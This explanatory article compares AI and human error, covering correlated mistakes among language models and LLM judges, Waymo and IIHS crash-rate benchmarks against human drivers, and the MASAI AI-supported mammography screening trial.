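Kappa records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two decision-makers can have a high kappa and still make quite different mistakes. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in a memory test. Fifty people and nine language models tried to repeat increasingly long lists of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20.

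To make the models forget more like people, the researchers either reminded them that human memory is limited or let them keep only four short notes. The models then failed at lengths closer to those that defeated people, but even when they failed on the same trials, they often made different mistakes:

| | People | Models told to imitate limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the right number of digits | 55% | 87% |
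| Chance of a wrong digit after a wrong digit | 71% | 56% |

The models in the table typically repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models that relied on notes often gave only the beginning of the list. Neither pattern was common in people. Without the instructions or the notes, the models hardly forgot anything, so these results are evidence about how well models imitate human forgetting.

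Comparing a person's answer with a model's can catch an error they both make only if their wrong answers differ. If both misread an invoice but write down different amounts, the mismatch shows that at least one is wrong. If they write down the same wrong amount, the match makes it look correct. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the comparison never catches an error they both make.

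Kappa also doesn't measure severity, so the 4% of items that both got wrong in the earlier example could be misspelled names or payments to the wrong account.

### Using one model to check another

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second AI model to check the first. This works well only if the two models make different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a 2026 study of such checks, summarises the best-known evidence, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which analysed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, the figure would be 33%.

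Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Similar training data could explain this, but so could faulty answer keys, because better models more often agree on correct answers that the keys mark wrong.

Models that judge other models' work also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on picking the better of two responses. Across ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. But three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

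When two judges have equal error rates, the correlation between their errors equals kappa. Suppose each errs on 8% of cases and the correlation is 0.56. The second judge then repeats about 60% of the first judge's errors. If a company accepts a verdict only when both agree, the error rate among accepted verdicts is about 5.1%. If the errors were independent, it would be under 0.8%. The second judge still helps, but much less than the company might expect from two judges that are each 92% accurate.

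Even different types of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. The models may all have read the criteria too literally. The human scorers may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" would be reasonable readings of the instructions.

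In forecasting, correlations can be even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the correlation almost unchanged. The paper describes the three models as effectively a single oracle with noise, and compares their correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

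That description may go too far. The human range comes from earlier research, so it may reflect different questions. Forecasting errors also correlate because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, however they reason. Two people who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

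A different model may still notice problems that the first model misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap between two reviews of the same work by dividing the number of problems that both reviews found by the number that at least one review found. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models. The difference is modest, and a lower overlap isn't always better, because the additional findings could be false alarms.

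A company can test a proposed checker on a sample of cases with known answers that the first model got wrong. The share of these errors that the checker catches is more useful than its overall accuracy. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking one model the same question several times in slightly different ways. This can help with random errors but not with a failure mode that affects every version. A check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up the cited source, is safer for that kind of failure.

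### How people judge an AI system's misses

People who evaluate AI systems treat some errors differently from others, partly based on what they would find easy themselves. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments on this. Participants saw sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI system had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the errors.

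In the first experiment, 33 participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100 on each of 48 sequences. The average rating was 95.0 when the system detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone who was relatively hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain view. Participants made only a small allowance for difficulty, giving ratings of only about 70 even when the missed person was barely visible.

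The missed person's position mattered more. For people who were hard to see, the average rating was 81.9 if the person was far away and off the tracks, but 36.3 if the person was on the tracks close to the train. Participants knew the system was only meant to detect people and couldn't assess danger. They still rated it lower for missing a barely visible person in front of the train than for missing an obvious one at the side.

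Ratings depended much less on how often an error occurred. They averaged 68.9 when the system missed someone in two of the ten images and about 56 when it did so in three, but were no lower when it missed the person in all ten. Ratings also depended on how Müller asked for them. When the system missed someone in plain view, participants rated the whole sequence 53.9, but their ratings of its ten images averaged 69.0.

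A railway can reasonably care more about a missed person on the tracks than one farther away. But an auditor comparing two detectors should count the misses at each distance from the tracks and assess the danger of each miss separately. Otherwise, a detector tested mostly on people in danger would score worse than one tested mostly on people at a safe distance, even if both missed the same share of people.

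## AI and human error in driving and medicine

Researchers have compared AI and human error in real work most thoroughly in driving and breast cancer screening. In both fields, they can count harm directly, as injuries or missed cancers, instead of asking people how bad an error looks. Studies of driving compare a company's crash reports with police records of crashes by human drivers, while the largest screening trial randomly assigned women to have their scans read with or without AI.

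### Building a human crash benchmark

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Comparing them with human drivers requires only a count of crashes and a count of miles for each group, but the counts must use the same definitions for both.

Human crash rates vary widely by location. In Waymo's published benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor baseline for either city. Waymo builds the benchmark from police and mileage records in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

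Comparisons of crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right one for comparison. Using the first would make the taxis' crash rate look about 1.8 times as high relative to human drivers as it is.

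Comparing crash rates also requires defining a crash the same way for automated vehicles and human drivers. A federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered any physical contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a minor collision. Waymo therefore compares outcomes that are harder to overlook, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

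Even some injury crashes never reach the police. The US road safety agency puts the share at about 32%, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 1 − 0.32 to estimate the full human rate. For all its cities together, this gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, the figure would be

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56

Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% below the corrected benchmark and 74% below the uncorrected one, so Waymo has a large advantage even without the correction. The choice of benchmark matters more for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's explanatory notes give the unreported share of these crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would multiply the police figure by 2.5 or 3.3. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

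### Waymo's own results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an injury crash rate 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less common, and no crash type was significantly more common.

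By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. It now reports these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in the vehicle counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. The breakdown of injury crashes by type is more informative, because it shows where the remaining errors and misfortunes lie:

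| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions account for about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but almost half of Waymo's.

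The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from differences in the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles across the five cities, while Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that its cars drive much better in San Francisco.

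### The IIHS study

Waymo accounts for unreported human crashes by adding an estimate of them to the benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, instead removed the automated-vehicle crashes that a person would not have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. An inflated airbag counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from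 someone who then left the scene usually didn't. A case was settled if two of the three researchers agreed, and all three discussed the rest.

They judged only 22% of the 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Sixty-four of these involved Waymo vehicles with no driver, over about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that rate is 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places and years. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

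The result depends on the filtering. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 455 reported crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles in the same period, or about 9 per million miles. IIHS's figures imply a human rate of about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these raw rates would suggest that Waymo's cars crash more than twice as often as people, whereas the filtered comparison has them crashing a third as often. The judgement about which crashes are reportable is subjective, but to erase the 68% gap, the researchers would have had to overlook another 136 reportable crashes, more than twice as many as they found.

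With 64 crashes, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. The results for single cities are much less certain:

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

Austin had few miles in the IIHS data, so its 4% increase means little. San Francisco's results are harder to dismiss. It has the smallest reduction of the three larger cities in one column and the largest of all in the other. The columns cover different outcomes and years, which may explain some of the gap. The benchmark probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area around San Francisco and didn't adjust for where the taxis went. If the taxis spent most of their time in the dense centre, where human drivers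 crash more often, the comparison understated the reduction.

The study's judgements are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its crashes. The study is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

### How the mix of crashes differs

Jang mainly asks whether self-driving cars, when they crash, have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. Answering this doesn't require mileage, so the comparison can include every company that files federal reports. But the mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet is safe, because a type can become a larger share of the total while becoming rarer. In Waymo's data, rear-end injury crashes nearly tripled as a share of the total even though their number was about half of what the benchmark predicts.

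Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, using a language model to classify the companies' descriptions. To guard against the reporting problem, he accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash. Two differences did:

- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share they have among human drivers.
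- Single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

The finding about single-vehicle crashes is better supported than the other. Jang checked the model's classifications against coded fields in the federal reports. The model had identified every known single-vehicle crash but had also mislabeled a few other crashes as single-vehicle, so its mistakes made the difference look smaller. He couldn't directly check its classification of turns across another vehicle's path because the federal reports have no field for them.

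Automated vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. The ratio for human drivers is one to one, since every rear-end crash between them has one driver who hits and one who is hit. In the IIHS results, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. This counts against the explanation that Waymo's cars get a low ratio by braking so abruptly that people keep hitting them.

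Jang also found that automated vehicles' crashes look milder partly because many of the cars are empty. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars also affect comparisons of injury rates, because they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good defense of the overall result, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

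A crash rate also differs from an AI error rate. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes from an earlier stage of Waymo's expansion and attributed most of them to human error. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off, which was unrelated to the driving software. A comparison with people should still include every crash, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit by someone else, and avoiding other people's mistakes is part of driving well. But the count omits errors that hurt nobody, such as blocking a street.

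### Open questions about driving

**Deaths.** Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers. Its total is only now approaching the 275 million miles that RAND calculated even a fleet with no deaths would need. The category of serious injury or death includes fatal crashes, but a 95% reduction in that category needn't mean that deaths fell by the same proportion. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can test situations too rare to wait for, but its results depend on how realistically it models the cars and people involved.

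Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tried to predict Waymo's rate of reported crashes in cities where it had little or no record. The model uses data from the four cities that have enough, giving more weight to those with similar streets, traffic and population. The 95% interval for Denver ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and the one for Miami from 0.05 to 11.3. The central predictions also look too low, since all are around 1 and the lowest rate in the four known cities was 2.9. Four cities are too few to show how performance changes with location. None of Waymo's main cities has much snow, so the existing record can't show how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

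IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox. These counts can't be converted into crash rates because federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage. Waymo's results don't apply to Cruise or Zoox because their vehicles and software differ from Waymo's.

**The choice of human.** Both benchmarks describe the average driving in an area, including driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right standard for estimating what happens if automated taxis replace a typical mix of traffic. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver would want a stricter one, but nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive. Suppose attentive drivers had half the average injury rate. Waymo's 82% reduction would then shrink to

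1 − 0.18/0.5 = 64%

Waymo would lose its advantage entirely only if attentive drivers had an injury rate less than a fifth of the average. Drivers of newer cars are another stricter standard, since those cars have better safety equipment. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo cites, Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% below the rate for all drivers and 90% below the rate for drivers of recent models.

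### The MASAI trial

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Swedish trial MASAI tested a process in which software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist then reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this process or to ordinary double reading.

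The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the best available measure of missed cases, although some were not yet visible at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported the final results. The first row of this table comes from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the last follows from the trial's specificity:

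| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | about 15 | about 15 |

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Using AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

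Adding misses and false alarms together would hide nearly all of this. The combined error rate is about 1.7% in both groups, because false alarms outnumber misses roughly ten to one. A clinic that told every woman she was healthy would miss about 8 cancers per 1,000 women and raise no false alarms, so its error rate would be 0.8%, about half that of either group in the trial. The two errors also do different harm, since a false alarm usually means more tests and days or weeks of anxiety, while a miss can delay treatment until the cancer has spread.

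The reduction in interval cancers is less certain than the gain in sensitivity. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the new process if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than the old one's. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new process passed. But the interval includes zero difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

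The clear rise in sensitivity came mostly from the extra cancers found by screening with AI, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed roughly 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the other. Some of the extra cases may be due to chance. Others were probably slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused trouble. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

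The evidence on overdiagnosis is fairly reassuring. According to the position paper, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to catch. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a greater concern. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75, compared with 89) or larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38, compared with 48), though the researchers report these figures only descriptively. Later screening rounds will be a better test, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the women in that group should have fewer cancers left to find.

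### A contest between reader and machine

Many studies address the simpler question of whether radiologists or software read mammograms better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services and compared it with the first radiologist who had read each one. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists. But it would also have recalled 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the radiologists. Per 1,000 women, the system would have found 1.8 more cancers and raised about 9 more false alarms, or five for each additional cancer.

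These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's, largely because the studies define a miss differently. The British study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram, long enough to include the next screening round, and it assessed one reader alone. Google's system therefore isn't necessarily worse than the one used in MASAI, even though sensitivity was 54% in the British study and 80% in MASAI.

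A contest also can't show what happens when radiologists use the software. The system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in the British study, but a flag leads to a diagnosis only if a radiologist acts on it and further tests confirm the cancer. Radiologists might dismiss correct warnings because so many others are false, or they might stop looking carefully at scans that the software marks as safe. These reactions can make screening worse even when the software is more accurate than a radiologist. Less accurate software can still improve screening if it catches cancers that radiologists miss.

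MASAI measured the result of all these reactions together. It can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of sending fewer scans to two readers, or show how well the software would do without a radiologist. A clinic considering the same process can use its result directly, but a developer who wants to improve the software will learn more from a contest.

Laboratory tests can also exaggerate how often radiologists raise false alarms. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an older laboratory test in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% with AI and their specificity from 77% to 79%. A specificity of 77% would mean 230 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, about 15 times as many as in MASAI. Laboratory sets usually contain a much larger share of cancers than real screening does, which makes readers more suspicious, and their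 mistakes don't send real patients back for more tests.

### Clinicians with and without AI in routine care

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) studied about 460,000 women in Germany's screening programme. The software marked mammograms that looked clearly normal and warned radiologists who were about to pass one that looked suspicious. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3) and had fewer false alarms (about 30.7 per 1,000, compared with 32.6). The study did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it could not measure how many cancers were missed.

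The German study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they may have been more inclined to use it for some kinds of scan than others. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could account only for recorded differences. The gain in detection is more credible because MASAI found a similar, though somewhat larger, gain of 29%, and another non-randomised study cited in the position paper found 17% more cancers with 32% fewer false positives.

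The German study also covers ordinary practice on a much larger scale. Conditions in practice can differ significantly from those in an experiment. When the British researchers ran Google's system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system recommends a recall. A clinic that kept the original setting would have had a different balance of misses and false alarms from the published results.

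### What trials and field data can each establish

The main advantage of a trial is that random assignment balances the two groups, even on factors nobody thought to measure. A trial also lets researchers count errors the same way in both groups. MASAI's researchers, for example, used one definition of interval cancer for both. The driving studies have to compare crash reports from a company that reports even scraped bumpers with those from human drivers, who leave a third of injury crashes unreported. Most of the disputes about the studies' results come from this difference in reporting.

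But trials are slow, and software changes quickly. MASAI's main result came out in 2026 for women screened in 2021 and 2022, and the trial used version 1.7 of the AI software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A clinic that buys version 2.1 therefore can't assume that it will have fewer interval cancers than MASAI did.

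Field data can show such changes as they happen, as well as outcomes too rare for most trials to measure. Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to compare serious injuries, which happen to human drivers about once every five million miles. But Waymo gets that many miles by pooling data from different versions of its software, so a recent version could be noticeably worse than average without yet changing the overall results much. Its taxis can also get advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so its crash rate, like MASAI's cancer rate, describes a process that includes people.

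Researchers could study the more common crash outcomes with a randomised trial. A ride-hailing company that offers both human-driven and automated cars could randomly assign willing passengers to one or the other, and fit the same sensors to both so that it recorded every crash. If the published rates are right, four million miles in each group would produce about 15 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 with automated cars, which would usually be enough to confirm a difference of that size. Professional drivers may be safer than average, in which case the trial would need more miles. A trial with four million miles in each group would produce only about one serious-injury crash, so researchers would still depend on field data for serious injuries and deaths.
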